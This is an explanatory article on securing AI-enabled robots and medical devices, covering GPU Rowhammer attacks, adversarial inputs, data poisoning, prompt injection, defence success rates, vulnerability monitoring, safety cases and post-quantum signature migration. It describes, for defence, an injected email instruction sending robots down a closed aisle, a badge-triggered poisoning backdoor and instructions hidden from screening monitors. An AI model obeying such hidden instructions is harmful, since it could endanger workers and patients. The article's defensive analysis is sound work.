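Error correction stopped the 2025 attack. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented an attack that defeated that protection. With error correction off, the new attack flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. When several bits flip in one small block, error correction can't repair them.

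With error correction on, the researchers caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000. Each error stopped the graphics processor until someone reset it. A robot that halts when its camera results stop would block an aisle, but a car would be left without camera results in traffic. Less often, the hardware changed the wrong bit when correcting an error and continued with false data. The researchers also used such errors to take full control of the host computer. The attack flipped no bits on the newer types of card they tried.

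The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, NVIDIA issued its notice on 21 August, and the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. For the almost four months before the notice, an owner who had recorded the affected cards as "mitigated by error correction" was wrong and had no way of knowing it.

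Searching for new CVEs wouldn't have helped either, because nobody assigned one. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, relayed NVIDIA's new advice to combine error correction with hardware isolation that limits which parts of the host's memory the graphics processor can reach. NVIDIA says this can block or substantially limit a takeover of the host. Lin and colleagues report one takeover with the isolation on, so this mitigation also needs an expiry date.

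NVIDIA also recommends watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. This may reveal an attack in progress, but the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

### Why one correction can't repair a model

An adversarial input can work by changing many pixels very slightly. Suppose a very simple model multiplies 10,000 pixel values by its weights, adds the results and reports a person if the total is above zero. One image of a person scores 3. If the weights have an average size of 0.05 and the attacker shifts every pixel by just 0.01 in the worst direction, the total falls by

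10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

and the person disappears. Real models are more complicated, but they too can add up many small changes into a large one. Engineers can retrain the model to recognise the altered image, but the attacker still has 10,000 pixels to work with and can look for another combination.

An attacker can build an error into a model by poisoning its training data. They might add pictures of people wearing a certain badge, labelled as empty floor. The model still passes its usual tests, because nobody in the test images wears the badge. Deleting the pictures afterwards doesn't change the model's weights, so engineers have to retrain it, and they can rarely be certain that they found every bad picture.

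A fleet server might use a language model to read maintenance emails and schedule the robots. In a prompt injection attack, someone could hide an instruction in one of these emails to send the robots down a closed aisle. David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, compares this with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can fix that flaw because databases have a way to mark input as data that they must never execute. A language model only predicts the next piece of text, and treats its owner's instructions and the email as parts of the same text. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

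### What an owner can do about the model

The most dependable response is to narrow the conditions of use. If the robot stays out of aisles with platforms and cranes, an attacker gains little by hiding a person above the scanning plane, whatever method they use. This makes the robot's routes longer. The boundary must also be one the attacker can't change, such as a physical barrier or a map held by a separate safety controller.

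David C recommends that ordinary software set the same kind of limits on language models. When a model reads a message from an outsider, it should have no more power than that outsider. The fleet server's model could then propose a route based on an email, but fixed rules would reject any route through a closed aisle. If the remaining risk is too high for the system, he suggests that the system may not be a good use for a language model.

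Adding an independent sensor helps when the trick that fools the first sensor doesn't also fool the second. Suppose an attacker can hide a person from the camera one time in five, and a radar at chest height misses a person one time in 50. If the failures are unrelated, both miss the person one time in 250. This advantage disappears if both signals pass through a computer that the attacker controls, so the radar should be able to stop the motors directly. The robot will also stop for false alarms from either sensor.

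Runtime monitors look for signs of trouble while a system is running. One could halt a robot if a person vanishes from the middle of the image between one frame and the next, but it would miss someone the camera never captured. For a language model, a monitor can screen incoming text, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* notes that a small screening model may not decode an instruction hidden in a puzzle that the main model can follow. A larger screening model would slow every request.

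Retraining can make known attacks harder, but it may also introduce errors on cases the old model got right. If none of these measures leaves an adequate barrier against the hazard, the owner should withdraw the model and use a simpler function or a person instead.

### How well the defences work

Most of the recent measurements concern prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its reply to the user. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could see the conversation they were interfering with, which made their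 task easier than most real attacks.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT 5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

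Safeguards around a model can make an even larger difference. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8 controlling a web browser, they cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true attack success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

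Small success rates matter because an attacker can keep trying. At 0.2% per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, since the same calculation predicts 3.0% for 15 attempts and the measured figure was 2.0%. Some targets evidently resist however often anyone tries. Willison (2026), discussing a system that survived 6,000 attempts, agrees that training has made the attacks much harder but still advises against using a model wherever an injection could do irreversible damage. That advice applies to systems where an injection could injure someone, because an injury is irreversible damage.

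How well a defence performs in tests depends on whether the attacker may adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed several defences that had seemed strong, and succeeded every time against one of them on a standard test. It reports a similar problem with image models, where training on a fixed set of altered images soon fails. Training gives meaningful protection only when it keeps generating new attacks against the current model. Even then, it protects only against the kinds of attack it generates, so a robot whose model was trained against printed patterns may still fail under a projected light.

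*RAISED* (2026) retrains language models to resist injections. Its developers tried an adaptive attack that made no progress, but they rightly didn't count its failure as evidence of protection. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) instead checks which instructions a model intends to follow, and reports substantial gains even against adaptive attacks. Both teams tested their own methods on office-style tasks, and neither result gives a failure rate that an engineer could use for a robot's camera or a pump.

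### A standard for medical devices

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) addresses these threats in CR515:2025, a report on machine-learning devices. AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025) gives the report's scope as data collection through maintenance. The FDA's recognition of the report took effect on 19 February 2026, and Arnett notes that hospitals can now ask suppliers about it when they buy equipment.

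Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* explains that CR515 describes 15 types of threat and adds them to the risk process in an existing AAMI standard, SW96. The manufacturer identifies the threats at each stage of the model's life, rates them by their effect on patients and chooses controls. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, part of the result might look like this:

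| Threat | Possible harm | Controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The model ignores small bleeds | Check sources and labels; hash the data | Scans that were already wrong before hashing |
| Adversarial input | An altered scan hides a bleed | Adversarial training; input checks | New kinds of alteration |
| Tampered output | "Bleed" becomes "no bleed" on its way to the doctor | Access controls; anomaly detection | An attacker with valid access |
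| Compromised library | Any of the above | Integrity checks on components | A flaw in the genuine library |

The last column shows the effect of having no patch. For an altered scan, the manufacturer might require a radiologist to read every scan that the software marks as clear, so that a hidden bleed delays treatment instead of preventing it. That control fails if the hospital later uses the software to decide which scans a radiologist reads.

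Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, says the FDA now asks many more questions about such threats, even for devices whose only connection is a USB port. CR515 gives manufacturers a good list of what to consider, but following it doesn't establish that a defense such as adversarial training will stop a new attack.

### Do AI weaknesses need their own system?

Specialists disagree about whether weaknesses like these belong in ordinary vulnerability handling. Those who want a separate system propose bug bounties with their own rules and dedicated centres for disclosing AI flaws. They fear that applying cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

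The best argument for separation is that the usual vulnerability records don't suit injection techniques. An owner closes a CVE by installing a later version. But an injection technique may work on several vendors' models, succeeding 5% of the time on one version and 2% on the next, so no version counts as fixed and a three-day patching deadline can't be applied. In the competition, some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families.

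*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite. Attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through the AI model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one will miss attacks that combine them. Security specialists also have experience with flaws that nobody can fully patch, such as Spectre in computer processors and weaknesses in the protocol that routes internet traffic. They block individual exploits, make attacks harder to carry out and add layers of defence. The paper suggests recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it.

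For someone responsible for a dangerous machine, the advocates of a single reporting system have the stronger argument about how flaws should be reported. A flaw in the inference server and a pattern on a jacket can both hide a worker from a robot, and both undermine the same claim in the safety case. With two systems, the people running each might leave a problem like GPUHammer to the other, since the fault is in a memory chip and the damage is in the model. But the advocates of separate systems are right that the two kinds of report can't always be closed in the same way. David C warns that people who expect a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection will build systems that depend on it.

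A shared system could handle both if it allowed an AI weakness to stay open with conditions. The entry for the jacket would have no "fixed" field. It would name the class (adversarial inputs) and describe the pattern. It might also record that the pattern hid a person in 40 of 100 test images before retraining and in 3 afterwards, that the robot must stay out of aisles with platforms, and that engineers will test new patterns in six months.

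## How does continuous monitoring differ from periodic review?

Continuous monitoring and periodic review differ in what triggers an assessment. Under continuous monitoring, staff take in threat and vulnerability information all the time, and an event such as a new advisory starts an assessment. A periodic review is a security assessment held at fixed intervals, such as every January, regardless of what has happened in between.

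| | Continuous monitoring | Periodic review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New advisory, exploit or configuration change | A date |
| Scope | Components and facts already on a list | The whole system, including the list |
| Depth | Hours on one flaw | Days or weeks on the design and its assumptions |
| Output | A decision about one flaw | A revised hazard analysis and safety case |
| Typical failure | Staff miss a real warning among many, or no warning exists | The findings go out of date, or the team copies last year's answers |

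Monitoring can reveal a new flaw in the factory robot's inference server because the server is listed in the SBOM. A review team can ask whether the SBOM is complete and whether the robot should depend on that server at all.

### What no alert reports

Suppose the factory builds a second platform beside the robots' main aisle in March. The software stays the same and every scan finds no problems, but the robots now pass more people whom only the camera can detect. A review team that walked the aisle in June would notice the platform.

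Reviewers can also question the threat model, which describes who might attack and what they can do. The robot's threat model may have been written in 2024 on the assumption that only a specialist could write an exploit for its edge computer. Reports since then of AI agents writing exploits have undermined that assumption, but none were about this robot, so they may never have triggered an assessment.

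Exceptions also accumulate, including deferred patches, temporary firewall rules and findings closed because an attacker couldn't reach the weakness. Twenty exceptions form 190 pairs, and any pair might give an attacker a route that neither exception gives alone, as the password file and the inference server flaw did. An assessor handling one alert usually checks the exceptions near one component, but a review team can examine all twenty together, end the ones nobody needs and look for such combinations among the rest.

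### How long a flaw waits

If vulnerabilities are disclosed evenly through the year and reviews take place every *T* days, the delay between a disclosure and the next review ranges from almost zero to almost *T* days. Every delay in that range is equally likely, so the mean is *T* ÷ 2 days.

The table adds the 43-day median repair time from Verizon's report. In the last column, the owner instead isolates the machine one hour after finding the flaw.

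| Checks | Mean wait | With 43-day repair | With isolation in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 183 days | 226 days | 183 days |
| Quarterly | 46 days | 89 days | 46 days |
| Monthly | 15 days | 58 days | 15 days |
| Daily | 12 hours | 43.5 days | 13 hours |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 43.0 days | 1.5 hours |

The totals are rough because they add a median to a mean. Checking daily instead of yearly cuts the total by about four fifths, but going from daily to hourly checks cuts it by only 1% if the owner still takes 43 days to install the patch. Shortening the repair by a week would save about fifteen times as much time as switching from daily to hourly checks.

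Hourly checks are worthwhile if someone can read the results and isolate the machine quickly, since some attacks take only a few hours. If the staff who read the results work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, an alert that arrives at a random time waits about 15 hours on average, mostly because of weekends. A daily check would be faster than that if a night shift read the results.

Yearly review alone is far too slow for flaws that attackers exploit early. About 40% of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck counted in early 2026 were attacked within 31 days, yet 92% of flaws would wait longer than that for a yearly review, and 66% would wait longer for a quarterly one.

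### How many alerts, and how many matter

At 40,000 new CVEs a year, about 110 appear each day. If 1% of them match something the factory owns, its staff have about one to assess each day. The number of new CVEs is now much higher than 40,000 a year. The table assumes that an assessment takes four hours and that one person works 1,600 hours a year.

| CVEs a year | Matches a day | Full-time assessors |
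|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 115,000 (rate for 2026 up to mid-November) | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 210,000 (rate for October 2026) | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The match rate and the four hours are guesses, which a factory could replace with its own figures after a month or two. Few factories could spare five people for this, so most would need a way to discard harmless matches quickly.

Many matches are probably harmless. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* cites an analysis of more than 60 million exposures by XM Cyber and the Cyentia Institute, which found that 75% did not lead attackers to a critical asset. Tenable and XM Cyber both sell tools for finding the exposures that do. An office's list of critical assets may omit safety-relevant items such as a robot's scanner settings.

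An automatic filter reduces the work but still lets false alarms through. Suppose 20 of 1,000 matches affect a safety function, and the filter passes 95% of those and stops 90% of the harmless ones. Staff then see 117 alerts, of which 98 are false, and they never see one dangerous flaw because the filter rejected it. A periodic review can search for that flaw among the 883 rejected matches. Checking 100 of them at random would find it only 11% of the time, so reviewers should start with those involving components named in the hazard analysis.

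Without a filter, staff would close 49 harmless matches for every dangerous one. At one match a day, a dangerous one would appear about every seven weeks. People who rarely find anything dangerous may start closing alerts without reading them properly. A manager can test for this by planting a fake advisory for a component the robot has, then timing the response.

A week without any matches can also be a warning, because the feed may have failed. At 1.1 matches a day, such a week would occur by chance only about once in 2,200 weeks if matches arrived independently. Matches tend to come in batches, so empty weeks are more common than that, but staff should still check the feed when one occurs.

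### Rules that require both

Several official rules combine the two approaches. ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, includes "continual" activities that run alongside individual vehicle projects. The manufacturer collects security information from chosen sources, decides which items need a closer look, analyses whether an attacker could exploit any weaknesses it finds, and manages the resulting vulnerabilities.

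UN Regulation 155 legally requires vehicle manufacturers to carry out continual monitoring and to report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. As Oberti and colleagues explain, an authority or technical service assesses the manufacturer's system for managing cyber risks during design, production and use, and the resulting certificate lasts three years. The regulation has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all newly produced vehicles since July 2024. Following ISO/SAE 21434 gives a manufacturer some confidence that its work fits the regulation's requirements.

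If renewing the certificate were the only check, a new flaw would go unreviewed for 18 months on average. At renewal, the assessor also examines whether the manufacturer's monitoring works, which the manufacturer can't learn from the alerts alone.

NIST's guide SP 800-137, published in 2011 for US federal agencies, defines continuous monitoring as maintaining ongoing awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. "Continuous" here means often enough to inform those decisions. An agency sets how often to check each security control, with more frequent checks for controls that change a lot or protect something critical. It also reviews the monitoring strategy from time to time.

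In *Impact of security on safety* (University of York), Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher advise reviewing an autonomous vehicle's hazard analysis periodically during operation, and also after updates to safety-related components or new threat or vulnerability information. The robot's owner could follow the same advice with a yearly review and a shorter one after each patch to the inference server. The yearly review would be necessary even if patches came every month, because nobody would look for a new platform while checking a patch.

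### FedRAMP's rules

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services that federal agencies use, is replacing monthly scans with more frequent checks. It called the monthly scanning that most providers with older certifications used "insufficient" (FedRAMP, 2026). The new rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP had planned to start in June 2027 but chose the earlier date after CISA issued its directive on patching deadlines (FedRAMP, 2026). Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which they lose it.

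The rules would apply to the robot's fleet server only if it ran on a certified cloud service, but they give an unusually precise idea of what an official body means by continuous. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to look for vulnerabilities "persistently" and recommends these maximum intervals for its four classes of certification:

| Class | Samples of similar machines | Parts likely to drift from their settings | Other parts |
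|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 days | 3 months | 6 months |
| B | 7 days | 1 month | 6 months |
| C | 3 days | 14 days | 1 month |
| D | 1 day | 7 days | 1 month |

These are periodic checks with short intervals. A flaw in a Class D sample waits half a day on average to be checked, but a flaw in a stable part of a Class B service could wait three months if the provider did only what the table recommends.

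The recommended response times range from 12 hours to 192 days after the provider has evaluated the flaw. For Class D services, the provider should at least reduce the possible harm within 12 hours if the flaw is among the most harmful and attackers can reach it over the internet and probably exploit it. With daily checks and a 12-hour response, the average total time is one day. Because the response is so fast, hourly checks would cut that total almost in half.

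According to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), some companies say they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, thinks such companies shouldn't be allowed to sell to the government. More frequent scanning wouldn't speed up their repairs.

The rules also change which findings get a deadline. Stiefel (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 2026 vulnerability rules make reachability a requirement* that every scanner finding used to get a repair deadline based on its CVSS score. Providers must now evaluate whether an attacker could reach and exploit a flaw before deciding what to fix. The change should help with false alarms, though Stiefel writes for Endor Labs, a security company.

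FedRAMP's broad definition of a vulnerability includes an out-of-date description of a security control and any failure in the provider's own process for finding vulnerabilities. Older guidance dealt mainly with CVEs. A similarly broad definition would be good for safety cases. If the robot's safety case says that only the fleet server can connect to the robot, and a technician has since opened another route, that false statement would be a defect that someone has to correct.

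The rules are weaker on the build-up of accepted vulnerabilities. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) advises agencies that they generally need to review an accepted vulnerability only when the provider adds it to its list, or when the agency updates its risk assessment because its use or authorisation has changed. This saves time with an online payroll service, but a newly disclosed flaw elsewhere can make a robot's accepted vulnerability dangerous even if the robot's use hasn't changed. The list therefore needs a review date as well.

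Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports critics' fear that providers will rush to meet the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure. Coalfire sells security assessments, but the fear is reasonable because a provider can run every scan on schedule and still fix nothing.

### Safety cases that stay up to date

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a dynamic document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. They warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision, and cite an older complaint about safety cases as "shelf-ware". They criticise developers of general-purpose AI models for concentrating on whether a model is safe at release.

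In a living safety case, each claim has an indicator that staff can check, a threshold and an owner. If the indicator crosses the threshold, the claim is open again, and the owner has to re-establish it or restrict the machine. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators in much this way. For the robot, part of the list might be:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Owner |
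|---|---|---|---|
| The planner receives the model's real output | Unmitigated flaws that give an outsider control of the edge computer | One | Security manager |
| The camera detects people | Times the scanner finds legs but the camera reports nobody | Three in a day on one robot | Safety engineer |
| Results arrive in time | Slowest response | 0.15 seconds | Maintenance engineer |
| Only the fleet server can reach the robot | Test connections from elsewhere that succeed | One | Network administrator |
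| Only genuine updates can replace the model | Credible reports of a weakness in the signing algorithm | One | Security manager |

A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose each of 40 robots meets 500 people a day and the camera misses one person in 2,000 whom the scanner detects. A threshold of two misses per robot per day would produce about one false alarm daily across the fleet, while a threshold of three would produce one every 12 days. If one robot's camera then became ten times worse, the higher threshold would reveal the problem after 2.2 days on average, compared with 1.4 days for the lower one. The extra delay is probably acceptable, because staff who get a false alarm every day may stop investigating alarms.

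An attack that hid everyone from the camera would cross this threshold within about ten minutes. But an attack that hid only people on platforms would never cross it, because the scanner can't detect people there either. A reviewer has to find that gap in a periodic review, and could then add a weekly test with a dummy on a platform.

Published guidance is less developed for operation than for design. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case for an autonomous system. The safety case's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life", but the guidance covers only activities before deployment and excludes operational safety management. Version 1.1, issued on 27 July 2026, mainly changed the verification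 stage and did not change this scope.

SACE requires engineers to define the conditions in which a system may operate and to plan what happens when it leaves them. An owner could use those conditions as a list of what to monitor. SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026), whose second version appeared in February, provides methods that cover a complex system's whole life.

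### A warning that no scanner could match

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They say the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both still plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

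The announcement gave no product, version or CVE, and there was no patch, so a scanner had nothing to check for. A person reading it could see that it might be relevant to the robot's signed updates, but couldn't tell whether it was.

An announcement in July was easier to handle. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and said that no production systems were affected. An owner with a list of the algorithms in each machine could have confirmed within minutes that none used HAWK. In December the same list wouldn't have been enough, but it would have shown which machines to worry about.

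The NSA had issued advice for military and intelligence systems three days before the joint statement. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the recommended steps, which include taking an inventory of algorithms and signature checks, prioritizing the signatures on firmware (the software built into a device), and planning to replace hardware where necessary. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that US agencies also said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography. The owner of a factory robot or an infusion pump therefore has good reason to hold an early review but no reason yet to switch the machine off.

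### What the owner should review

The review starts by listing every place the device checks a signature. On the robot, these might include the start-up software, operating system updates, model files, the fleet server's certificate and technicians' remote logins. For each one, the owner needs to know the algorithm, where the device stores the key, and what an attacker could install with a forged signature. An ordinary SBOM may name the cryptographic library without recording which of its algorithms the robot uses, so the owner will probably have to ask the manufacturer.

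The owner should next look for barriers that share a signature algorithm. The laser scanner's controller may also accept signed updates. If it uses the same algorithm as the edge computer and an attacker can reach both, one method of forging signatures could defeat both the camera and the scanner, even though they have separate sensors and processors.

The next question is whether the algorithm can be changed. Crypto agility is NIST's term for the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. The hardest part to change is often the hardware root of trust, the built-in code or key that a device relies on to verify everything else. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that root-of-trust algorithms may be difficult to update during a device's life. According to NSA slides, a root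 of trust has to stay secure for as long as the hardware lasts, so it has to move to new algorithms sooner, and the lead time for many systems can easily be a decade.

A manufacturer has to complete a remote migration to a new signature algorithm before the old one fails, because the update that installs the new algorithm is usually signed with the old one. Once attackers can forge old signatures, devices can't distinguish the genuine update from a malicious one, and a technician may have to visit each device.

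The device also needs enough memory and processing power. In a March presentation, Stern (2026) listed the algorithms approved for commercial products in US national security systems, including ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, which could be a problem for a small start-up program. For firmware, Stern listed LMS and XMSS, which are built from hash functions. With these, the manufacturer must never use the same one-time key twice. If it restores its signing system from an old backup and repeats a key, an attacker may be able to forge an update.

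The owner can then compare the device's retirement date with official timetables. Under US policy, new commercial products for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older systems that can't run them face removal by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that Britain recommends large organisations have a plan by 2028 and complete migration by 2035. A hospital that buys a pump in 2026 and keeps it for 12 years would use it until 2038. If the pump's root of trust can't change, the hospital should budget for an earlier replacement or buy a different pump.

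Until the migration, the owner can make a forged update harder to deliver. The robot could accept updates only from an isolated maintenance network, with a technician present. Before installing a file, the technician could compare its hash with one the manufacturer supplies through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a known number. This comparison helps only if the forger can't also change the hash the manufacturer supplies.

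The safety case should keep open the claim that only genuine updates can replace the model, with these controls as conditions. The owner should revisit the claim when someone names the affected algorithm or the manufacturer answers, or after three months if neither has happened.

With daily monitoring, the owner would have learned this news within about a day, while a yearly review would have taken six months longer on average. If replacing the hardware takes ten years, that delay adds only 5% to the total time, so a thorough review matters more than a quick one. Speed would become important if someone published a working method of forging signatures. An owner who already had the list of algorithms could then isolate the affected machines the same day.

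### Has anyone compared the results?

Neither FedRAMP's notice nor York's advice on hazard reviews cites a study comparing injuries, or even successful attacks, under continuous monitoring and periodic review. Such a study may not exist for AI-enabled machines. The argument for monitoring is mainly that it reduces delay, while periodic review is justified mainly by problems that don't trigger alerts.

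A good comparison of continuous monitoring and periodic review would be difficult. If 2% of factories suffered a serious attack each year and monitoring halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 factories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Injuries are rarer than attacks, so a study of injuries would have to be larger still. Factories that monitor continuously probably have more money and better-trained staff, and they may record more attacks because they notice more of them. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning factories to yearly or quarterly reviews, giving all of them the same daily monitoring, and planting a few harmless faults to see which group finds them.
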